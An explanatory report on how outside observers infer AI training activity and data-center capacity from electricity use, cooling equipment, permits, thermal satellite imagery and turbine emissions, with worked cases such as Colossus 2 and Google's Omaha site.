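# Inferring AI training activity from data-center power, heat and cooling

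## How a training run shows up as electricity and heat

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that create and run artificial-intelligence models. A training run, the largest single job at such a site, is a computation that takes days to months and produces or improves a model. A large run draws tens to hundreds of megawatts, as much electricity as a small city, and almost all of that energy leaves the buildings as heat. Because both the electricity and the heat cross the site's boundary, people with no access to the computers can sometimes measure them.

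That makes power and heat a side channel, meaning a physical trace of computing that reveals something about the work. An outsider might measure them to find out when training is happening, how large it is, and what kind of work the machines are doing. A rival company or government might want this information for its own ends, while an inspector might use it to check that a country is keeping to an agreement on AI. In discussions of such agreements, the operator runs the data center, the verifier checks it, and the declared workload is what the operator tells the verifier it is running.

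### From the grid to the chip

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical layout in which the utility delivers electricity at 13,800 volts and transformers in an on-site substation step it down. The current then runs through uninterruptible power supplies, whose batteries carry the load if the grid fails, and through distribution units that divide it among the racks that hold the servers. Converters in the racks and on the circuit boards lower the voltage further, to about 1 volt at the chip.

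A rack of current AI servers draws over 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center draws about 10, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Megawatt racks are on the way. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Grid to Chip* that such a rack would need about 20,000 amperes at the customary 48 volts, which is why designers are moving to 800 volts.

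A meter's reading depends on where it is installed. Facility power is everything the data center draws, including cooling and electrical losses. IT power is the part that reaches the servers and their network. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. If 100,000 AI chips, typically graphics processing units (GPUs), draw 600 watts each, they use 60 megawatts in total. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment, and then by a PUE of 1.2. This gives 104 megawatts of IT power and 125 megawatts of facility power, about twice what the chips use.

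PUE varies widely from site to site. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) puts the industry average for 2026 at 1.52, though new large sites routinely report 1.3 or less, and Google reports 1.09 for its own fleet in 2025. The same 104 megawatts of servers would draw 159 megawatts at the industry average and 114 at Google's. These PUE figures are yearly averages, and a site's PUE at peak is usually somewhat higher because it needs more cooling on a hot afternoon.

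Power is the rate of energy use, so the energy a training run uses depends on both how much power it draws and how long it lasts. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on one server, changing only how many images it processed at a time. One run drew 4.68 kilowatts for more than 26 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. The other drew 6.26 kilowatts but finished in about five hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. An observer can therefore infer little about the size of a job from a single power reading without also knowing how long the job lasted.

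### From the chip to the outside air

A chip stores none of the electricity it uses and does no mechanical work with it, so the energy immediately turns into heat. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), the cooling system has to remove heat equal to the IT power plus the losses in the building's own equipment.

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how three connected loops carry heat out of a data center. In the first, air or liquid absorbs heat from the components. AI servers increasingly need liquid, which flows through metal plates fixed to the chips. A heat exchanger transfers the heat from this liquid to water in a second loop. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, then moves the heat into a third loop, which runs to an outdoor cooling tower. There the warm water falls through a stream of air and some of it evaporates,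 and the air leaves the tower hotter and damper.

Many sites use a shorter cooling chain. An air-cooled chiller needs no tower because its fans blow outside air over the refrigeration coils. Some newer designs also leave out the chiller and use a dry cooler, in which fans blow outside air across pipes of hot coolant. Masanet estimates that if the servers can accept coolant at 45 °C, a dry cooler works until the outside air reaches about 40 °C, which few climates exceed for long.

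The heat that leaves the site tracks the computing, but the electricity used for cooling also depends on outdoor temperature and humidity, so facility power can rise on a warm day even when the computing load hasn't changed. The water and metal in the cooling loops also take time to warm up and cool down, so rapid changes in the chips' power that are clear in measurements on an electrical cable fade before they reach the outside air.

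### The life of a training run

Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all the chips compute together, then exchange results before starting the next step together. Power is high while they compute and drops during the exchange, when many of them are waiting. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a 50,000-GPU job that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 during the exchange. The peak works out to 700 watts per GPU, so the figure evidently excludes the rest of the server and the cooling. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) shows the same pattern in measurements at a much smaller scale. The power of eight servers training a language model followed a square wave, with regular drops across all eight.

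The steps repeat at a rate called the iteration cadence, often near one per second but sometimes far slower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports steps of about 20 seconds.

In their account, the machines in a run at that scale must open connections to one another before training starts, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step then takes several minutes because the software has to compile code and prepare its data. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the typical training load that follows as a steep climb and then a long stretch of high, roughly constant power demand, with fast swings on top.

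During training, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which the run can resume. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites an interval of 100 steps, or roughly 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step, for runs of about 100,000 GPUs. The accompanying dip in power may last only milliseconds.

Failures have a larger effect on power draw. In ordinary synchronous training, one broken GPU stops all the others because none can begin the next step without its results. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to recover from each, which could leave only 8 minutes in 18, or 44% of the time, for training. With 32,000 GPUs, the share was 95 to 97%. Meta divided the machines into groups that can fail separately, so the healthy groups keep training while one restarts. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective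 training time to 80%. An outside meter would presumably record shorter interruptions instead of long site-wide ones.

When the run ends, power falls, but not to zero. The eight-GPU server that Latif and colleagues measured drew 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model and 1.86 kilowatts while idle, nearly a quarter as much. The end of a run may often not be visible, because another job takes over the chips.

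That other job need not be a major run. Morrison and colleagues added up the GPU time behind Olmo 3, a family of openly published models, and found that 82% went to experiments, failed attempts and other development work rather than to producing the final models. A cluster can stay busy for months without running any very large job.

### How other work differs

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Each request begins with a burst of power as the chips process the whole prompt, followed by a lower draw while the model writes its answer piece by piece. Requests arrive at different moments, so the bursts even out across a large site. Lockwood, in notes comparing training and inference, quotes measurements from cloud data centers in which training moved the load by up to 37.5% of the available power capacity within two seconds and inference by no more than 9%. For a 50-megawatt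 cluster, those limits are about 19 megawatts for training and 4.5 for inference. Inference load also rises and falls with users' waking hours.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset. Its power draw alternates between high and low, as in a full training run. In the power model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which later work on detection has adopted, fine-tuning alternates more slowly than a full run and has deeper dips.

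Reinforcement learning doesn't fit neatly into the division between training and inference. The model produces many attempts at a problem and then learns from the results. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as inference, though its purpose is training, and it took 87% of the energy spent on the stages specific to Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. The GPUs that generated attempts drew about 600 watts each, while those that did the learning drew 130 to 220 because they spent three quarters of their time waiting. Anyone who tries to identify training by its rhythm could miss this kind of work. It was a small part of that project's energy use, at 98 megawatt-hours compared with about 1,500 for the base model, but developers who rely more on reinforcement learning will have a larger share of training that resembles inference.

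### What the meter's settings leave out

A meter's sampling rate is how often it reports, and its averaging window is the span of time each reading covers. For example, a training load might repeat once a second, drawing 35 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and 7 megawatts for 0.3 seconds. A meter with a one-minute window would report the average, 26.6 megawatts, every time, so its readings would not show the cycle. Ten readings a second would not show it either if each were averaged over the preceding second. With a half-second window and two readings a second (2 hertz), the readings would alternate between 35 and about 18 megawatts if the windows lined up with the cycle.

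Slow readings can show when a site becomes busy and, over weeks, how much energy it uses. Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs. To convert energy into FLOP, they need the number of FLOP per kilowatt-hour, which depends on the type of chip and on utilization, the share of the chip's peak computing rate that the work achieves.

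Slow power readings are least useful for identifying what kind of work the GPUs are doing. Sampling once a minute, Latif and colleagues found that a stress test that keeps the GPUs busy with pointless arithmetic drew 7.97 kilowatts, almost the same as the 7.92 kilowatts for real training. Operators can also make faster readings less informative. Large power swings can damage generators and transformers on the grid, so some sites reduce the swings with batteries, chip settings or filler work, a practice engineers call power smoothing.

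### Who is in a position to look

Observers work from four vantage points, and each gives a different view:

- A satellite or aircraft can see the buildings, substation and cooling equipment and, with a heat camera, which parts are warm at the moment of the picture.
- A party to the electricity grid, such as the utility, can see the site's total draw day and night, in as much detail as its meters record.
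- Someone reading the building's own telemetry, the readings that equipment reports automatically about its state, can see power and cooling broken down by room, rack or machine.
- An inspector with a meter on the supply cable can see fast changes in the load without relying on the operator's instruments.

The third view comes from the building-management system (the computers and sensors that control cooling, power and ventilation) and from related software that collects readings from the racks.

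One meter may not cover a whole training run. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings, and a job can extend over several campuses. When it does, the load at every campus rises and falls at the same times, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), so a grid company with readings from more than one substation might be able to link them to the same run.

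Much of the overhead monitoring of data centers is public. Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains an open database of AI data centers from satellite pictures, building permits and company statements, and sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to tell whether a site is operating. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a range of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies similar methods to sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. It also cites researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use.

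Commercial analysts sell similar information. SemiAnalysis offers companies a data-center model that draws on satellite images. SatVu, a British company, released the first pictures from its heat-sensing satellite HotSat-2 in May 2026. UP42 sells SatVu's images, and its *SatVu* page shows one of a data center in Abilene, Texas. Interest in this information comes partly from hedge funds and commodity traders, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*.

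Intelligence services probably do the same with better instruments, though they do not publish the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence among six ways states could check one another's compliance. Another is a set of sensors outside the chips, including power meters, that the verifier does not have to take on trust.

A small group of researchers who design verification methods study such sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out that an inspector's meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less, to recognize synchronous training. They tested this on simulated power traces because they had no measurements from a real data center.

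## Estimating a site's capacity from its cooling equipment and permits

Analysts have to find a data center and estimate how much power it could draw before they can meter it or photograph its heat. The estimate gives an upper limit on the site's power use. A site with cooling for 200 megawatts can't run 400 megawatts of servers without overheating them, but it can run at half its capacity or stand empty.

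### Finding the site

Analysts at Epoch AI usually start their searches from company announcements, local news, social media and other databases. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they checked satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they found data centers owned by Amazon and Microsoft.

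Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 meters per pixel, show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images at 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a nearby electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories usually lack. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

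Permits provide much of the information that the pictures don't show. Backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air, so a US developer normally needs an air-quality permit for them. Many local governments post these permits online. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, and the application often includes the address, the owner and blueprints. Developers often install enough generators to power the whole site, but some install far fewer, especially at the largest AI data centers. A search for "data center" can miss a project. Many local zoning codes have no such category, so developers may apply for "light industrial" land instead, according to Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building*.

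### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI begins with cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power, as its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told the reporters of 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The analysts first identify the type of equipment. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans, while a cooling tower has a few much larger ones. They then count the units and the fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor area of each unit. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the heat each unit can remove. Two formulas turn that into power:

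IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, a permit document confirmed the cooling estimate. The analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit document listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat, so the towers can remove 212 megawatts.

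The last step is to estimate the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI calculates the overhead from data sheets. For other makers' chips, it uses 1.74, a figure based on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server system. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then expresses the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same peak performance.

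### Colossus 2, step by step

Colossus 2 is a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that the AI company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built around an existing warehouse. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to February 2025. It counts 121 air-cooled chillers in a picture from September 8 of that year, enough for about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* had counted 119 by August 22 and also estimated roughly 200 megawatts.

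The chiller estimate can be checked against SpaceX's later filing to sell shares to the public, which described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that to mean the servers alone and adds 14% for the network and other computing equipment, which gives 239 megawatts of IT power. The chiller estimate was therefore about 16% too low. Each chip and its share of the equipment draws about 2.2 kilowatts. At that rate, an analyst who had only the chiller count would have inferred about 92,000 chips. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI used the cooling estimate to judge which picture the filing's figures belonged to.

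Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 490 megawatts in early April 2026 and 946 in mid-June. The June figure again comes from the filing. An estimate based on the cooling equipment gave about 850 megawatts, and one based on the gas turbines that supply the site gave about 900.

Those turbines stand across the state line in Mississippi and provided all of the site's electricity as of May 2026, according to Cleanview, a commercial tracker. Cleanview estimated from satellite images that there were 59 turbines with a total capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. State regulators had issued a permit in March for 41 permanent generators totaling 1.2 gigawatts, but xAI had not yet installed any of them. The permitted total was therefore close to Cleanview's estimate, but it was for different machines.

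### How far off the estimates are

Equipment specifications alone don't give a precise estimate, because a site's real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, the errors have been smaller. In the two cases where the analysts learned the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect, and where they had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of it. However, they had tuned the model on the same reference data, so that range probably understates the model's error. Epoch AI also reports that an estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 200 megawatts, that range is 143 to 280 megawatts, with a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside it.

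Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the estimate of a site's capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, some from reported figures and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147. Across the eight planned buildings, that range would give a campus total of 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts.

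### Checking announcements against pictures

The Federation of American Scientists study, by Christina Krawec, compares companies' announcements with overhead images. In October 2024, the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Krawec followed its construction from May 2024 to November 2025 in free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

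Khazna said on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a picture from the day before shows a perimeter and disturbed soil. Its press release of April 21, 2025 called the "steel structures" complete, but the builders had not finished the foundations on April 3, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Krawec acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but in April of that year it moved the end of the "initial project phase" to December 2026.

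Krawec's other case was the original Colossus in Memphis, which was already running. The local utility had published a satellite picture that labeled one substation as 8 megawatts and a future one as 150. Krawec saw a third substation about the size of the larger one and inferred another 150 megawatts, which matched what the utility said it would supply. The cooling equipment was less informative because it only narrowed the capacity to between 200 and 500 megawatts, a range that includes the published 300.

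The gas turbines at Colossus were easier to count. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. Regulators approved 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

Epoch AI has made similar checks. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, but satellite pictures showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) was also too early in forecasting that the site would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. Epoch AI later put the site's IT power in April at 490 megawatts, which implies at most about 690 megawatts for the whole facility at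 a peak PUE of 1.4. The site passed 1 gigawatt between April and mid-June.

### What the ceiling hides

Even an exact capacity figure is a poor guide to how much power a site uses. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 large US sites with an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts. Its central estimate is that the sites drew 58% of capacity on average, with scenarios from 48 to 70%. That central estimate amounts to 82 terawatt-hours in a year, compared with about 141 if the sites had run at full capacity. The 58% comes from modeling rather than meter readings, and the sample mixes cloud and AI work. A site devoted to one long training run may well operate closer to full capacity.

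Operators also install equipment before they need it. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* describes a few fans on one building that show odd colors in a satellite image, probably because they were turning while the satellite recorded each color at a slightly different moment. It still rates the site at 0 megawatts because construction was continuing. Epoch AI often has to infer the opening date from the state of the building. Its *Google Omaha* counts the first building as operational six months after builders finished the roof. A heat image or a grid reading would be better evidence.

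Spare cooling units also inflate the estimate, because an operator may install more than it needs so that one breakdown doesn't stop the servers. In Omaha, Epoch AI credits each finished building with 79 megawatts of IT power, although the building whose towers it counted has 210 megawatts of cooling. Spare towers could explain part of that gap, and the operator may also have left room for hotter chips later. In such cases, a disclosed chip count is better evidence of capacity than a fan count, and Epoch AI trusts it more when it can get one.

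Misidentified equipment can produce much larger errors. When the analysts applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The fans they had attributed to cooling towers belonged to air-cooled condensers. Other sites have almost no visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, yet it has no obvious fans outside. Water-cooled chillers are also hard to count because they usually stand indoors. For those sites, an analyst has to estimate capacity from substations, generators and permits. Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as servers grow denser.

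Overhead images don't show who is using a data center. SpaceXAI owns the original Colossus, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of its computing capacity. The deal didn't require any changes on the roof, so analysts learn about such deals from companies and the press.

Even when the power estimate is right, a wrong guess about the generation of chip could throw off the estimate of computing capacity almost threefold. Epoch AI assigns the same 79 megawatts to every building at Omaha, but it estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first and 111,000 in the third, because it infers that Google filled the later building with newer chips. Chip counts can also be misread, because Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs. People who write of 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 GPUs, so a literal reading would double the count.

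### Could a large site stay hidden?

The biggest campuses are hard to miss. Epoch AI measured 0.39 square kilometers for the original Colossus, 3.5 for Abilene and 11 for Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana. The sites it tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt, which leaves plenty of time to photograph them. Pictures from that period can show the foundations, from which an analyst might estimate how many rows of racks the building will hold.

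Reusing an old building shortens the visible phase. xAI began converting a former Electrolux building into Colossus in late April 2024 and had 139 megawatts of IT power there by early September.

The best public evidence on smaller sites comes from a program that researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with about 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with about 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary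 air conditioning.

A training run that draws tens of megawatts at one site is therefore above the size at which Clymer's program worked. But this was a single test on buildings that nobody had deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can't rule out an operator actively concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They add that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

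Telling a data center from other heavy industry is a separate problem from estimating its capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, and suggests that cooling is the best clue for telling them from other industrial buildings. Power lines also help narrow the search. Even public images show the lines that serve aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of electricity, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it unlikely that any large data center now runs on buried transmission lines. It suggests that inspectors might have to visit every smelter, because a smelter could disguise a data center. Baker and colleagues expect underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites to be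 hard to find with images and inspections, and would also use the records of companies that supply data-center equipment.

Sales records can help limit estimates of how many AI chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, which puts a rough upper bound on the size of the largest secret cluster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic and estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips if they agreed to look for them together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips.

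Newer chips also make small sites more capable. Epoch AI projects that a single 79-megawatt building at Omaha will hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2028. At the same capacity per megawatt, a 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that Clymer's program could find, would hold about 50,000.

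## Telling from heat images whether a site is running

A fan count gives a site's capacity, but an ordinary photograph rarely shows whether the machines are on. A thermal image sometimes does, because most equipment gets warmer when it runs.

### What a heat camera measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and hotter surfaces give off more. A thermal camera measures radiance, the amount of this radiation arriving from each patch of the scene, and software converts it to temperature. *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026) describes the steps for Landsat, a series of US government satellites. The software calculates the radiance at the top of the atmosphere, converts it to a "brightness temperature", and then estimates the temperature of the ground. Brightness temperature is the temperature at which a perfect emitter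 would give off the same radiation. Real surfaces give off less than a perfect emitter, and the air absorbs some of the radiation on its way up, so the last step must correct for both. Bare metal emits so poorly that a hot, shiny duct can look cold.

*HeatMat* (2026) simulated heat in a Detroit district and compared the result with a Landsat image taken at about the same time. The two had the same pattern of hot and cold areas, but their temperatures were offset, probably because the Landsat data were uncorrected. An analyst can therefore trust the contrast between two similar chillers in one image more than the temperature of either.

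Even a perfect temperature reading would not give the power, because most of the heat leaves in moving air, and the amount depends on how much air moves as well as how warm it is. At data centers in Phoenix, air-cooled equipment blew out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than its surroundings, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). With a rise of 10 °C, it takes about 10 metric tons of air a second to carry away 100 megawatts. If the load doubles and the fans move twice as much air, the exhaust is no hotter than before. The camera detects the coils, fans and casings but barely registers the exhaust, because it works at wavelengths that pass through air.

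By a rough calculation, little of a data center's heat leaves as radiation. Suppose the servers in a 100-megawatt data center keep 50,000 square meters of roof and machinery 10 °C warmer than they would otherwise be. At everyday temperatures, a surface radiates about 6 more watts per square meter for each extra degree, so the additional radiation comes to 3 megawatts, and the other 97 megawatts leave in air or water vapor.

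Cooling towers are harder to judge because a tower can remove 100 megawatts by evaporating about 40 kilograms of water a second and still be little warmer than the air around it. In cold weather the vapor often condenses into a white plume that an ordinary photograph can show. A plume is good evidence that a tower is working, but its size depends heavily on the weather, and a heavily loaded tower may produce none on a warm, dry day. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers never produce plumes because they don't evaporate water.

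### Free satellites mostly record the building

Scientific satellites provide free images of the whole world, but each pixel covers an area much larger than a row of chillers. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) compared surface temperatures before and after data centers opened, using measurements from MODIS, a NASA instrument, on a 500-meter grid. They used 6,733 data points outside dense cities from 2004 to 2024. The surface was 2.07 °C warmer on average after opening, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C, and there was a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometers away. If the servers caused that warming, free images would be enough to tell when a site starts up.

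Heat from the servers almost certainly didn't cause most of the warming in the study. The writer Andy Masley points out that a 500-meter pixel covers 250,000 square meters, and that roofs and paving can be 20 °C hotter than grass on a sunny day. Replacing 25,000 square meters of grass with them would then raise the pixel's average by 2 °C, even with no servers. He also calculates that the heat of a 100-megawatt site, spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometers, comes to 12.5 watts per square meter. Ground in a light breeze loses at least 10 to 15 watts per square meter for each degree it warms, so even if all the heat went into the ground, the rise would be about 1 °C. Masley thinks 2 to 5% of the heat might reach the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C, while the study's graph shows 1.5 °C at that distance.

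Uptime Institute reaches the same conclusion. It puts the data centers in the study at only 10 to 20 megawatts and notes that their heat leaves in a plume, while the sun warms their concrete roofs and car parks.

Masley has no good explanation for why the temperature jumps around the opening date instead of rising during construction. He suspects that the opening dates are unreliable. Server heat doesn't explain the jump well either, since operators usually fill a data center over months, which should warm the site gradually.

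The ground at a site can change long before the servers arrive. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov measured greenness at 42 large US sites. At Meta's Hyperion, greenness fell sharply after construction began in 2024 but stayed the same on the surrounding farmland. Bare soil and concrete are warmer in the sun than crops, so a coarse thermal image would probably have shown a change there too, even with no computing on the site.

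Marinoni and colleagues had opening dates but no readings of electrical load. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared satellite surface temperature with a data center's metered load, so there is no measured error for converting one into the other.

### Images sharp enough to show equipment

SatVu sells much sharper images. Its HotSat-2 satellite launched in March 2026, according to SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service on June 29. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) gives a pixel size of 3.5 meters and a scene of 16 square kilometers, large enough for most campuses.

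| Satellite or instrument | Pixel size | How often | Time of day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | about 1 km, or 500 m in a processed version | daily | about 10:30 am and 1:30 pm for daytime images | Masley; Marinoni and colleagues |
| Landsat | 100 m | every 16 days | near midday in the Detroit image | *HeatMat* |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | to order | day or night | SatVu |

In a heat image with 3.5-meter pixels, each 5.5-meter fan on Google's cooling towers in Omaha is about a pixel and a half across. An analyst could tell one tower from the next, but the small fans on an air-cooled chiller would blur together.

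HotSat-2 appears to be the sharpest commercial thermal satellite in service in late 2026, but it is a single satellite. The 20 passes a day that DataCentreNews UK mentions would need SatVu's planned fleet. In September, Hydrosat (2026) announced Osiris, a group of thermal satellites intended to provide daily coverage, which was still being planned in November. Faleti (2026), in *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*, reports that Hydrosat will also develop high-resolution thermal imaging for government surveillance. EarthDaily (2026), whose satellites have 22 bands, some of them thermal, had enough satellites in orbit by July to begin commercial service and expected to start later in the year.

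Drones and aircraft can get closer, fly before dawn and return the next night. Epoch AI also uses its drone footage to identify cooling and power equipment. But somebody has to get near the site, which may be impossible in a country that restricts access.

### The Rockdale image

On December 16, 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. The company says heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards clearly shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The release doesn't include counts of active and dormant chillers or transformers, temperatures, load figures or the date of the image.

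The picture was probably about two years old when SatVu published it. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, dates it to 2023, before the HotSat-1 satellite failed that December. SatVu had no working satellite by then, as Payload noted, although its release included the phrase "near-real-time activity". SatVu didn't name the mine, but the Space.com article says Riot Platforms' 700-megawatt mine is in Rockdale.

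The image makes it plausible that a satellite can distinguish working equipment from idle equipment, but the only public evidence of which equipment was running is the vendor's statement. To test this, an analyst who hadn't seen the site's meter readings could try to rank by power use images taken on days when the meter read, say, 20, 60 and 100% of capacity. No such test appears to be public.

SatVu's reading of a heat image of a Cuban refinery can be partly checked against an outside source. *First light, real insight* (SatVu, 2026) describes a HotSat-2 image of the Hermanos Díaz refinery from April 25, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. The announcement supports SatVu's reading that the refinery was on. However, SatVu published the image on May 7, after the announcement, and refinery furnaces are far hotter than data-center chillers.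 SatVu also captioned a night image of an Australian gas plant as "running at 50% operational capacity", without explaining how it got the figure.

### Heat and exhaust from gas turbines

Sites that generate their own electricity are easier to check. A simple-cycle gas turbine turns well under half of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases most of the rest through its stack as exhaust at several hundred degrees. The stack should stand out much more clearly than a chiller in a thermal image. A hot stack shows that the turbine ran recently, which a permit or a count of turbines can't show.

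The most careful public measurement at an AI site tracks the turbines' exhaust gas instead of their heat. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the power plant that supplies Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over North America every hour, with pixels of 2 by 4.5 kilometers. TEMPO first detected the plant's nitrogen oxides in December 2025, at about 530 kilograms an hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour.

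That average is about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour expected under the plant's state permit, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 26 times. The permit figure is based on every turbine having equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, but by late July only 14 of the 69 on site had it, so the higher emissions don't show that the plant made 19 times as much electricity.

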